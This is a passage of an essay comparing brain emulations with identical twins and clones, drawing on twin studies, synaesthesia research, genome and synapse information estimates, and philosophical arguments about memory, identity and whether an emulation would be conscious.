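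The similarity depended on the film making sense. The researchers scrambled the same clip into a meaningless flicker with the same brightness and mix of coarse and fine detail. When people watched this twice, no part of the brain responded reliably alike. Where people looked had only a minor effect on the similarity in most visual areas, though cuts between scenes explained part of the similarity.

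Lu and colleagues did not study twins, and they used a different scanner and film from the twin study, so the two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable. A second viewing also isn't a true repeat, because the viewer already knows what will happen. This probably makes people look less similar to themselves than they would if they could see the film for the first time twice.

A study of behaviour does allow a direct comparison. Han and Adolphs (2020), in *Estimating the heritability of psychological measures in the Human Connectome Project dataset*, took 37 scores for each of 1,189 people. The scores came from questionnaires and tests on personality, emotion and thinking. They put all the scores on a common scale and treated each person as a point in a space with 37 dimensions. The distance between two people *p* and *q* is then

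d(p, q) = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (p₃₇ − q₃₇)²]

Forty-six people took all the tests twice. For 26 of them (57%), the second set of results was closer to their own first set than to anyone else's. When the method failed to match someone, it often came close, and on average a person's own earlier results ranked twelfth closest of 1,189.

The researchers then checked whether 298 people with an identical twin in the sample were psychologically closer to their twin than to anyone else. This was true of 21 of them, or 7%. Random guessing would have produced an average of 0.25 correct matches, so identical twins clearly do resemble each other. But most of the 298 had dozens of closer matches than their twin, nearly all of them unrelated to them, and half had at least 47.

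This gap must come from lasting differences between twins that arise from development and from each person's own life. Imprecise tests can't explain it, because both searches used the same 37 scores. Han and Adolphs point out that the retest sets an upper limit on how well any search for twins could do. Genes can't explain the gap either, because the retested people were also identical twins, and each had the same genome as a co-twin whom the method would rarely have picked out.

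The 57% is a rough estimate because the group of 46 was small, and a richer set of tests would probably recognise people more often. Brain scans can already recognise people more often than that. Han and Adolphs cite a study of 126 people in which researchers used brain connection patterns to match two scans of the same person with up to 94% success.

### Personality and feelings

Some of the 37 measures come close to measuring experience, because people report how sad, frightened, angry or satisfied they feel. For life satisfaction, identical twins in this sample were less alike than fraternal twins. This is most likely due to chance, with only 90 fraternal pairs, rather than to an unreliable questionnaire, since people gave consistent answers when they took it again. Even with so few pairs, a strong genetic effect would probably have shown up.

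Identical twins are moderately alike in personality in general. Han and Adolphs quote heritabilities of around 0.4 from earlier research and 0.48 from a large meta-analysis. By the formula used above for brain scans, the typical gap between identical twins is then at most 72 to 77% of the gap between two strangers. Knowing one twin well helps predict how the other will react to a joke or an insult, but not reliably.

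Even this likeness may not be wholly genetic. Twin studies assume that identical twins don't grow up in more similar surroundings than fraternal twins do, but people may treat children who look the same more alike, and many identical twins share a placenta. Researchers disagree about how large this problem is. One study adjusted for how similar the twins' surroundings were and found significantly lower heritability for only one of 32 traits. The dispute matters less for a comparison with emulations than for genetics, because twins who are alike through upbringing are still alike.

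### Colours that only one twin sees

Identical twins' personalities differ in degree, but sometimes one twin has a whole kind of experience that the other lacks. The best evidence concerns *synaesthesia*, in which an ordinary sight, sound or idea automatically sets off an extra sensation. For example, the letter A may always come with red, or music with moving coloured shapes. About 4% of adults, and probably more, have some form of it (Neufeld, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2025, *Genetic and environmental contributions*).

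Brang and Ramachandran (2011), in *Survival of the Synesthesia Gene*, argue that synaesthetes' colours are sensory rather than just learned associations, like the one most people have between bananas and yellow. When a synaesthete looks at a colourless letter or number, a brain region that responds to colour becomes active within about 110 milliseconds, much as it does when the eye sees a colour. Synaesthetic colours can also make some characters on a page stand out as a group. However, according to the University of Sussex's *Synaesthesia research* page, most people with coloured letters have a "feeling" of colour, and only some see it on the paper.

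*Synesthesia in twins* (Bosley and Eagleman, 2015) describes two earlier cases, one of identical sisters and one of identical brothers, in which only one twin had synaesthesia. One proposed explanation for the sisters was that their cells had switched off different X chromosomes, as in the cloned cat whose coat didn't match its donor's. This can't explain the difference between the brothers, because males have only one X chromosome.

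To find out how common such pairs are, Bosley and Eagleman contacted people who had taken an online test for synaesthesia and had mentioned a twin. The test presents each letter, number, weekday or month three times in random order, and the person picks a matching colour from a palette of 16.7 million. Synaesthetes choose nearly the same shade each time, which other people find hard to do. In every pair analysed, at least one twin was a synaesthete. Both twins were synaesthetes in 17 of the 23 identical pairs (74%) and in 4 of the 11 fraternal pairs (36%). In the other six identical pairs, one twin associated letters, numbers or dates with colours and the other did not.

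The percentages are uncertain. The difference between the two kinds of twins narrowly missed statistical significance, and it shrank when the researchers used a stricter cut-off for the test. The twins were volunteers who mostly judged for themselves whether they were identical. Pairs in which both twins see colours may also be keener to join the study, which would make twins look more alike than they are.

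Taylor, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic and environmental architecture of synaesthesia*, avoided most of these problems by surveying 2,131 pairs of 18-year-old Swedish twins from the general population. The twins said whether they had each of eight common kinds of synaesthesia, fully or to some extent, and received a score from 0 to 8. The scores correlated at 0.48 in identical twins and about 0.21 in fraternal twins. The researchers attributed 46% of the variation to genes and 54% to the "non-shared environment". That term is misleading because it covers everything that makes twins differ, including developmental noise and careless answers. The study relied on self-reports and did not test the twins' synaesthetic colours.

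In the smaller study, both twins were synaesthetes in three of four same-sex fraternal pairs, but in only one of seven brother-and-sister pairs. Bosley and Eagleman wondered whether same-sex twins play with the same coloured letters and pick up the same associations. The Swedish data also cast doubt on this idea. With more than 700 pairs of each kind, Taylor and colleagues found correlations of 0.22 for same-sex fraternal twins and 0.21 for brother-and-sister twins, so the earlier difference was probably due to chance. Growing up in the same home had no detectable effect on the scores, though the study could have missed a small one.

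Identical twins who both have synaesthesia need not have the same experiences either. According to the University of Sussex, most identical twins seem to have different colours and different types of synaesthesia. A seven might be green for one twin and purple for the other, and they would still count as a match in a study of concordance. At least one pair of boys does share the same colours for numbers. Genes may have made them prone to synaesthesia, but their particular colours came from a jigsaw they had as small children.

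### Twin telepathy

Many people believe that identical twins can sense each other's thoughts or pain at a distance. Even if they could, this would be communication between two minds, and each twin would still have their own experience. The belief is hard to test because twins often think alike. If both like the number seven, one can correctly guess that the other is thinking of it without any message passing between them.

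A fair test therefore has to separate thinking alike from telepathy. Susan Blackmore and Frances Chamberlain tried this in 1993 with twins and ordinary siblings. In some trials the sender chose what to transmit, and in others the experimenters selected it at random. Twins had an advantage when the sender chose, as one would expect if they think alike. With random targets there was no evidence of telepathy. Two emulations started from the same scan would presumably do better than any twins when the sender chose, but no better than strangers with random targets.

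## What would an emulation share with its original that a twin does not?

An emulation would separate from its original after decades of mental life and would start with the memories, habits and opinions formed in that time. Two emulations of the same person would think alike because they would both start with these. Identical twins separate within about two weeks of conception, before either has a brain, so they start with none.

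### When twins separate

Nobody can watch twins form in the womb, so embryologists have long inferred when an embryo split from the membranes around the twins. In the 1950s George Corner proposed that the later the split, the more membranes the twins share, and textbooks adopted his scheme without direct proof. In this scheme, if the embryo splits in the first three days, each twin has its own outer membrane (the chorion) and its own inner sac (the amnion). Twins who separate between days 4 and 8 share a chorion, and those who separate between days 8 and 13 also share an amnion. Later splits are incomplete and produce conjoined twins.

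In *Clonal dynamics of monozygotic twinning in early human embryogenesis*, Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2025) used mutations to trace which early embryonic cells each twin came from. A cell in the early embryo picks up about one new mutation each time it divides and passes it on to all its descendants. The researchers sequenced DNA from cheek swabs of 22 pairs of identical twins and checked which early mutations both twins had, and in what share of their cells. Twins should descend from different cells if the embryo splits when it has only a few, and should inherit about the same mixture of cells if it splits later.

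Of the eight pairs who had shared an amnion, seven had nearly the same mixture. The amnion forms at around day 8 to 12, so Yoon and colleagues conclude that twins who share one separate after that. In 12 of the other 14 pairs the mixtures clearly differed, which suggests an earlier split. For one of these pairs the team also had placenta samples, in which the twins' cell lines had separated before day 5 or 6. Contrary to Corner's scheme, whether twins shared a chorion did not reliably indicate when they had separated. The method dates when cell lines separate, and the embryo may physically divide at a somewhat different time. But even at day 13 an embryo has no brain, because the nervous system only begins to form in the third week.

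### What a genome leaves open

When twins separate, they share mainly a genome. A rough calculation shows how much smaller a genome is than a description of an adult brain.

DNA has four letters, so each letter takes two bits to record. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium's *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022) contains 3.055 billion of them:

3.055 billion × 2 bits ≈ 6.1 billion bits ≈ 0.8 gigabytes

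People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, but the two are so alike that recording the second adds little.

For the brain, we need the number of synapses and the space needed to record each one's strength. Zanichelli and colleagues quote estimates of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. The figure of 100 trillion is probably too low, since the most precise count is 164 trillion for the neocortex alone, but it is adequate for a cautious estimate.

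The usual figure for strength comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. In a piece of rat hippocampus, they looked for places where one nerve fibre had formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it, and size is a good guide to strength. The pairs matched so closely that the full range of sizes had room for 26 distinguishable steps. Recording one of 26 steps takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, so:

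100 trillion × 4.7 bits = 470 trillion bits ≈ 59 terabytes

This is roughly 75,000 times the size of the genome, and it does not include which neurons the synapses join. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) calculates that picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits. Doing this for 100 trillion synapses would take another 3,700 trillion bits, or about 460 terabytes.

The figure for strength is uncertain because it rests on ten pairs of synapses from a rat. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same tissue by another method and got 24 steps and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives only 1.9 to 3.4 bits for synapses from several mammals. But even at 1.9 bits per synapse, the total is 24 terabytes, about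 30,000 times the size of the genome.

A human genome therefore has to contain rules for growing the brain's connections rather than a list of them. A simple rule can specify many connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the example of "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which is enough to lay out a grid of any size. They also tested the idea on an artificial neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A "genome" of about 2,000 numbers could generate all of the network's roughly 600,000 connection strengths, and the resulting network got 94% of digits right before any training, compared with 98% for a fully trained one.

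The only way to find out how alike two brains are is to compare them, because the genome's capacity doesn't settle the question. *Lost in translation* argues that the gap between what the genome can hold and what a full description of the brain would require is so large that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. But a large gap doesn't prove this, since two grids that follow the same nearest-neighbour rule will match at every point, however large they are. The roundworm's genome, by Shuvaev and colleagues' figures, has room for a complete list of the worm's connections about two thousand times over, yet many of those connections vary between worms with the same genes.

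The 59 terabytes may also overstate how much information a brain contains. *Constructive connectomics* makes this point about a similar figure of roughly 10 terabytes for the mouse. A plain list of connections allows for every pattern of wiring, most of which could never grow.

The calculation is more useful for comparing what a clone and an emulation would start with. The clone has only the 0.8 gigabytes, while the emulation would have whatever the scan recorded of the developed brain.

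### Waking up as the original

Suppose that Maria, a 40-year-old translator, survives a scan and an accurate emulation of her starts running the same day. Assume the emulation is conscious, which is a separate question. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a similar case in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*. A scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body, and a machine on Mars builds a replica out of living tissue. The replica thinks he is Parfit and seems to remember Parfit's life up to the moment he pressed the button that started the scan.

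Maria's copy would wake in much the same state. She would have Maria's *episodic* memories. *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012) describes these as representing the what, where and when of an event, such as eating chicken for supper yesterday. She would know Portuguese, love Maria's daughter and still be annoyed with Maria's brother about that morning's phone call. She would intend to finish the novel Maria is halfway through translating, and remember which sentence was giving her trouble.

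The emulation would also believe that she was Maria, and for the same reasons as Maria. Both would remember lying down in the scanner before waking up. If they woke in identical rooms, neither could tell from her memories which of them she was.

Some things might not carry over so well. Physical skills depend on a particular body, so the copy might type badly at first if her virtual hands were the wrong size. A map of synapses and their strengths also leaves out the electrical activity at the moment of the scan, and the newest memories may not yet have changed any synapse in a lasting way. The copy might therefore wake with the last few minutes missing, as if from a general anaesthetic. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. If the model handled the brain's slower chemical signals badly, for example, the copy might have all of Maria's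 memories but an unfamiliar temperament.

Maria's identical twin, Clara, was also at Maria's tenth birthday party, but she remembers seeing Maria across the table. An emulation of Maria would remember sitting in Maria's chair and seeing Clara.

### Remembering an experience that may be someone else's

The copy may not *remember* the party in the ordinary sense of the word, because people can remember only events that they were aware of at the time. Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, calls this the "previous awareness condition". If the copy is a new person who began today, she fails this condition, since she was never at a party 30 years ago. Yet she can recall the taste of the cake, which she could not do if she knew about the party only from a diary or a photograph.

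Shoemaker introduced the term *quasi-memory* for knowledge of this kind. To quasi-remember an event, a person must be in a state of mind that corresponds to an awareness of the event that someone, not necessarily the same person, had at the time. That awareness must also have caused the present state of mind in an appropriate way. An ordinary memory is a quasi-memory in which the earlier awareness was the person's own.

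Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, also uses the idea. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout quotes his definition, which has three conditions:

1. A person has a belief about a past experience that seems in itself like a memory.
2. Someone did have that experience.
3. The belief depends on the experience in the same way as a memory would.

The third condition excludes some impressions that feel like memories. Clara might have heard about Maria's fall from a horse so often that she now seems to remember falling. Someone did fall, but Clara's impression comes from the story, so it isn't a quasi-memory. The copy's impression comes from the trace that the fall left in Maria's brain.

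The copy's impression depends on what happened to Maria in as much detail as her own memory does, even though the trace has gone through a microscope and a computer. If the horse had been grey, both would remember a grey horse. One could object that the copy's impression no longer depends on the fall "in the same way", a phrase that Parfit's definition leaves open. If the phrase requires a living brain to hold the trace throughout, the copy has only very accurate impressions, but that requirement seems too strict.

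Quasi-memory also removes the usual guarantee that someone who accurately remembers doing or experiencing something was the one who did or experienced it. Shoemaker compares remembering John shouting that Johnson should be impeached with remembering shouting it oneself. The first memory could be perfectly clear and still be wrong about who shouted, because the man may have been John's double. The second can't be wrong in that way, since nobody accurately remembers shouting but misidentifies the shouter. A quasi-memory can be wrong in that way, so the copy could be right about every detail of the fall except that she was the one who fell.

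She may be right. Parfit (1999) explains in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* that quasi-memory does not imply that the two experiences belong to the same person. It doesn't rule this out either, so we can say that the copy quasi-remembers Maria's life without first deciding whether she is Maria.

### A day later and ten years later

Suppose a clone of Maria is born on the day of the scan. The table compares the copy, the twin and the clone with Maria from that day on, assuming the copy runs at normal speed.

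| | Copy | Twin, also 40 | Newborn clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of copying | Quasi-remembers all 40 years of Maria's life | Remembers 40 years of her own, some of them spent with Maria | Has no memories of Maria's life |
| A day later | Differs from Maria by one day's experience | About as different from Maria as before | Is one day old |
| Ten years later | Shares the first 40 of Maria's 50 years | Has more memories of her own, perhaps of many of the same events | Is a ten-year-old with her own childhood |

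After one day, it would probably be hard to tell the copy from Maria using tests. In the study of 37 psychological measures, people's results matched their own earlier results far more often than they matched an identical twin's. An accurate copy's scores should be about as close to Maria's as her own would be if she took the tests again.

Their days may still have been very different. Maria has gone home and rung her brother to apologise. The copy has learned that she is the copy and that someone else is sleeping in the bed she thinks of as hers. This news alone could change her more in a day than an ordinary month would.

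After *t* years, the share of the copy's life that she has in common with Maria is 40 / (40 + *t*). It falls to 80% after ten years and to half after forty. They would have less than this in common in memory, because people forget much of their past and alter the rest as they retell it. Maria and the copy might come to disagree about the horse. Their personalities would probably change more slowly, so at 50 the copy may well still be more like Maria than Clara is, but this is a guess, because nobody knows what ten years in a virtual body would do to someone.

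The clone would be hardest to compare with Maria, because they are never the same age. At ten she may look very like Maria in old photographs, and she might have a similar temperament. But she would have grown up in a different decade with different friends, and she would not know Portuguese unless someone had taught her.

The shared part also depends on how fast the computer runs the copy. At ten times normal speed, the copy would live through 100 years in Maria's ten, and the shared part would fall to 29%. At the speed of the Fudan University simulation, 1/120th of normal, one day for Maria would be 12 minutes for the copy, and ten years would be about a month.

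The copy must also be able to learn. Eon's virtual fly cannot form long-term memories, and a human emulation with the same limitation would hardly change from the Maria who was scanned. Ten years later, Maria would have changed, but the copy would still be planning to finish the novel.

### What drives copies apart

In *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2023) considers a man called Bob whom a machine has duplicated. Kent assumes that the scanned man and the replica are both conscious and convinced that they are Bob. At first they differ only in where they are, but this gives them different experiences and memories, which affect their moods and behaviour. Kent thinks that even a tiny difference, such as one Bob seeing a 0 and the other a 1 in otherwise identical experiments, would have some effect. He expects the two to develop at least subtle differences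 of character, though they may remain more alike than any two ordinary people.

Kent gives no evidence for the effect of a single digit, and many small differences presumably fade, since most of what people see in a day leaves little trace. Others grow because they lead to further differences. If one Bob takes an earlier train and meets someone he later marries, his next ten years will differ from the other Bob's. The inbred mice that shared an enclosure grew less alike in their habits over three months, though they were young and had never been exact copies.

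Copies of an emulation diverge only if something differs in what happens to them or in the random numbers their programs use. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines many emulations of one woman, Alice, on separate computers that nothing outside can affect. Each Alice lives in an identical virtual world. Whenever the program needs a random event, it takes the next number from a list prepared in advance, which is the same on every computer. Since the same program with the same inputs always does the same thing, every Alice lives exactly the same life, down to the outcome of each coin toss.

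No one could keep Maria and her copy in step like this. Living synapses release their signals partly at random, and Maria's brain can't be given a list of numbers to follow. The two would start to differ even if they sat in matching rooms and heard the same words. Kent also notes that no physical process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If a person's consciousness or identity depended on the exact quantum state of their brain, no scan could reproduce it. Brain emulation assumes that a coarser description is enough.

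Errors in the model would make the copy differ even more from Maria. If the simulated synapses strengthened a little too easily, the copy would form habits faster than Maria, and the difference would grow each year. A second copy from the same scan would have the same fault, so the two copies might stay more like each other than like Maria.

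## Would an emulation feel anything, and would it feel the same?

If the emulation is accurate, Maria's copy would say that she was conscious, because Maria would. The copy's claim therefore can't show whether she feels anything. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, argues that a computer could have experiences just like ours, but accepts that an outsider seems to have no way to check.

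### How we know that a twin is conscious

Nobody observes anyone else's feelings, so we have to infer them. Philosophers call the difficulty of justifying this inference the *problem of other minds*. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2016, gives examples of how little behaviour proves. A diary is full of reports of feelings, but nobody thinks it has any. *War and Peace* contains more complex thoughts than most people express, yet we believe that a mouse is conscious and the novel isn't. If a monk took a vow of silence and then gave up facial expressions too, we would still believe that he had feelings.

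Several readers objected that books are poor mimics because they don't answer back. One of them, Tom Davies, added that other people are obviously conscious because they are physically built like him. The Splintered Mind, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, notes that some philosophers too rely on biological likeness as well as behaviour.

We know that Maria's twin, Clara, is conscious because she behaves like a conscious person and her brain consists of the same kinds of cells as Maria's. An emulation of Maria's brain would be organised much more like the original than Clara's brain is, but it would contain no cells. Since Clara resembles Maria in both material and general organisation, we can't tell from her case which of the two matters for consciousness. Davies thinks that organisation is enough and expects emulations to be conscious. Someone who thinks that living tissue is necessary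 can agree with him that other people are conscious but disagree about emulations.

### Caplan and Hanson

Caplan was criticising *The Age of Em*, a book by his friend Robin Hanson about a future society of emulations, or "ems". Hanson said he was making no philosophical claims. Caplan replied on Econlib that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind", since the book is almost entirely about the lives of ems rather than biological people. Hanson later answered on Econlib that it would be awkward to keep writing "machines that act like humans" instead of "people", and that very little would happen to biological humans in the period he describes.

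Caplan thinks the value of a future full of ems depends on whether they feel anything. If they feel nothing, nobody can make them better off, and preferring trillions of them to a world with humans could be the worst moral mistake ever made. He believes they wouldn't be conscious. A reader quoted on Econlib asked why anyone would expect an em to be a perfect substitute for a human mind in every respect except consciousness. Another suggested that engineers might keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness. Hanson replied that we know of no part of the brain for self-awareness that one could remove and leave the rest working.

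Hanson's main argument, in the Overcoming Bias post *All Is Simple Parts Interacting Simply*, is that feelings need no extra ingredient besides the ordinary physical parts of the brain. If such an ingredient affected what people say, it would have to push on matter strongly enough to move their mouths, and physicists should have noticed it by now. If it didn't affect what they say, people would have feelings and also say that they do, but the feelings would play no part in making them say it. Hanson finds this coincidence too remarkable to believe.

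In *A Philosophical Bet*, on Bet On It, Caplan objects that no physics textbook even tries to explain how firing neurons amount to pain. Nobody can see pain through a microscope, so finding only physics in the brain's parts doesn't show that pain is physical. He adds that even someone guided by neuroscience should conclude that feelings need a biological brain. His example of the difference is that you could put out a fire by pouring a real brain over it, but not a simulated one.

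This last point holds even if Hanson is right about physics. He argues against a non-physical ingredient, but feeling could be an ordinary physical property that neurons have and computer chips lack. However, every brain anyone has dissected was biological, so we can infer little about what else could have feelings from the fact that all known feelings come with biological brains.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

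*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives the best-known argument for conscious emulations. *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers defends the principle that two systems with the same *functional organisation* have the same qualia. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's state depends on inputs and on the earlier states of the other parts, but not what the parts are made of. It must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, which for a brain probably means describing single neurons. The two systems must also be in matching states at the time. Chalmers notes that without this condition, his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organisation, though certainly not his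 experiences.

The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain feels nothing.
2. In principle, surgeons could turn the brain into that system by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does exactly the same job. The organisation, and so the behaviour, would stay the same throughout.
3. Experience is present at the start and absent at the end, so it must either vanish suddenly at some point or fade gradually.
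4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly. Replacing a single neuron would have to wipe out a whole field of experience, and switching between the neuron and its chip would turn the experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
5. It is also unlikely to fade, because a rational person would then be completely wrong about his own experience.
6. So the silicon system probably does feel something.

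Most of the dispute is about fading. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the operation, at a basketball game. Joe's organisation is unchanged, so he praises the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his headache. But if his experience has faded, he sees only a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. He believes what he says and reasons as well as ever. In every case we know of, fading experience goes with a change in what someone can do. Someone falling asleep, for example, doesn't go on believing he is wide awake.

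In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) adds that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. He is probably right about what people will believe, but the friends and relatives would behave normally whether or not they felt anything.

### Could Joe be wrong about what he feels?

John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that a program can produce a mind, imagined the operation differently. As the chips take over, your sight goes and you want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say calmly that you see a red object. In this version, you are right about what you are experiencing but have lost control of your behaviour.

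Chalmers has a good reply, which is that your panic would have to be happening somewhere. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, when they supported thoughts about basketball, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. Nothing in the system has changed in a way that could amount to a new belief or a wish to scream. Searle's version would require thoughts that don't depend on anything happening in the brain.

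Others point to patients with Anton syndrome, who have become blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is damaged and Joe's isn't. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this assumes what Chalmers is trying to prove. If Joe's experience has faded, then his ability to judge his own experience is failing badly, and we can call him healthy only if we already assume that health depends on functional organisation alone.

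Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports this objection and agrees that Chalmers needs firmer support here, but he prefers a reply in which nothing fades. Suppose that consciousness is a certain pattern of brain activity, as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the metal with gold a speck at a time. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze, but it never turns into a statue of someone else. Likewise, there would be no definite answer to whether Joe was having his original vivid experience, but he would definitely not be having a duller one, so nobody who was clearly conscious would be wrong about what he felt.

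This requires consciousness to have borderline cases, like baldness, which Chalmers and many other philosophers find hard to accept. Mogensen replies that humans evolved from single cells by small steps, and a sharp line between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one seems incredible. He also offers a comparison for readers who still think there must be a sharp line. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Experience might also stay vivid as the physical process underlying it weakens, until that process can no longer support any experience.

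The case is harder for Mogensen if the surgeons first replace all the neurons that handle vision and leave the others alone. One would expect Joe to go blind, keep his hearing and insist that he could see, which is the kind of mistake that Chalmers finds unbelievable. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that the neurons for hearing produce experience only as part of a pattern that spans the brain. Joe's hearing then becomes uncertain along with his sight. This is odd, because the rest of the brain goes on supporting hearing when a stroke destroys someone's visual cortex, and it isn't obvious why filling the gap with working chips should make hearing uncertain.

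Even if Mogensen's reply works, it shows only that the biological view can survive the argument, not that the view is true. His reply doesn't rely on the separate worry that neurons might be irreplaceable. If no chip could do everything a neuron does, no silicon system could have the same organisation as a brain. Chalmers points out that his principle could still be true in that case, since it is only about systems that have the same organisation. But the principle would then not support the idea that an emulation would be conscious.

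### Would red still look red?

The fading argument gives a reason to think that Maria's copy would have some experience, but the copy might still see blue where Maria sees red and call it "red", as Maria does. The copy wouldn't be wrong about how vivid or varied her experience was, so the case of Joe doesn't count against this possibility.

Chalmers therefore offers another thought experiment, in which Maria and a silicon duplicate of her brain do see different colours. If we replace her brain with silicon a tenth at a time, the colour she sees must change noticeably at some stage, because nobody can get from red to blue in ten steps too small to notice. We then install the chips that make the difference at that stage in Maria's head as a spare circuit, with a switch to change between them and her own neurons. Flipping the switch makes the apple on her desk look blue to her instead of red,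 and flipping it back makes the apple look red again. But her brain's organisation is the same either way, so she doesn't flinch, frown or think that anything has happened. Chalmers finds it absurd that someone who is paying full attention could fail to notice the colours she sees changing back and forth.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find it absurd that introspection could miss a real change in experience. We should expect it to, because the switch leaves the signals reaching the rest of the brain exactly the same. This seems right, since Maria could notice a change only by comparing the new colour with her memory of the old one, and the set-up guarantees that the comparison will come out the same. Chalmers has also lost some confidence in the argument, which he once thought stronger than the fading argument and, according to Mogensen,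 now thinks weaker.

Chalmers admits that the switch can't rule out a difference too slight to notice, such as a red that is a shade darker. It also can't rule out differences at the edge of vision, where Maria isn't paying attention, though it would be strange if colours depended on the brain's material only there.

### Simulated rain is not wet

In the version of Searle's own argument that MIT gives its students, a person who doesn't know Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English for matching some symbols with others. By following the rules, the person can give sensible answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word. A computer also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. In 2010, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese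 Room Argument*, he extended the conclusion to consciousness. He argued that the same program can run on machines made of different materials, so it can't include the "biologically specific powers of the brain".

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine. But he thinks an artificial mind would need the brain's power to cause mental states, and that simulating the process is not enough. On his view, a simulated brain doesn't feel anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anything wet.

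Chalmers replies that although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is a matter of organisation. Neither example shows whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. Chalmers relies on the gradual replacement argument to show that it is like computing, so if that argument fails, his reply gives little reason to think an emulation would be conscious.

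Chalmers wouldn't expect the person in the Chinese room to understand Chinese. In one of his examples, tiny people replace the neurons in a brain, then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one person does all the work. Chalmers thinks that if the records affect one another as the neurons did, the whole system would have experiences, and the worker would only be helping it run. Many people find this ridiculous. He replies that it seems just as unlikely that a hundred billion neurons would produce consciousness, even though they do.

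### Does the kind of computer matter?

According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a single whole, beyond what they do separately. This degree, called Φ (phi), depends on the machine's physical layout, not on the program it runs. In an ordinary computer, each transistor affects only a few others, and the circuits lack the dense two-way connections of the cortex. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have therefore argued that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on such a computer would feel next to nothing. Under the theory, a machine with physical circuits laid out like the brain's connections could be conscious.

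If they are right, Maria's copy could have a rich mental life on one machine and none on another, while saying exactly the same things on both. They could accept that replacing each neuron with its own chip preserves consciousness, since this might keep the physical layout. But they would object to Chalmers's next step, in which one worker or one processor takes over the jobs of all the others.

Some of the theory's implications are hard to believe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates, which does nothing anyone would call intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted this and held that such a grid would be conscious. Many people would see that implication as a reason to reject the theory, including its conclusion about computers.

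Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks consciousness probably depends on life. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and on his account they do this by constantly predicting and adjusting things like temperature, blood pressure and blood sugar. He thinks emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. Each neuron also has to keep itself alive by taking in energy and rebuilding its own parts. If what a neuron computes can't be separated from what it does to stay alive, the idea of replacing it with a chip makes much less sense. Wang Huaping similarly argues that consciousness depends on energy-consuming processes in one particular physical system, and that copying the system's abstract structure can't recreate consciousness.

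An emulator could respond by simulating the metabolism as well, but Seth would say that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, which brings back the dispute about simulated rain. Chalmers's general reply is that nobody can explain how either silicon or neurons could be conscious. He says the gap is "just as wide in both cases", and he knows of no difference in principle that would favour neurons. Seth suggests one, but he hasn't shown that staying alive produces experience, rather than just being something every conscious creature so far has also had to do.

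None of these arguments is close to decisive. Chalmers gives the best reason to think that an emulation would feel something, because his opponents have to accept either a person like Joe or some equally strange alternative. But his argument applies only to a system that does everything the brain does, down to the smallest part that matters, and nobody yet knows how small that part is.

### Would the copy need a body?

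Even if Maria's copy were conscious, she would have a very different body from Maria's. Clara has the same kind of stomach, hormones and aching knees as Maria, while the copy would have a robot or virtual body, which might get hungry only if somebody had programmed it to.

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, argues that losing the body would profoundly change an uploaded person. He writes that every self we have ever met had a body, and that we love people partly for the way they hold a knife or sip their tea. He thinks the best an upload could hope for is a "stripped-down, rudimentary self". He also doubts that the brain produces the mind. Damaging the brain damages the mind, but he argues that this doesn't prove the brain produces it, because painting a window black also stops us from seeing, even though the window doesn't produce our sight.

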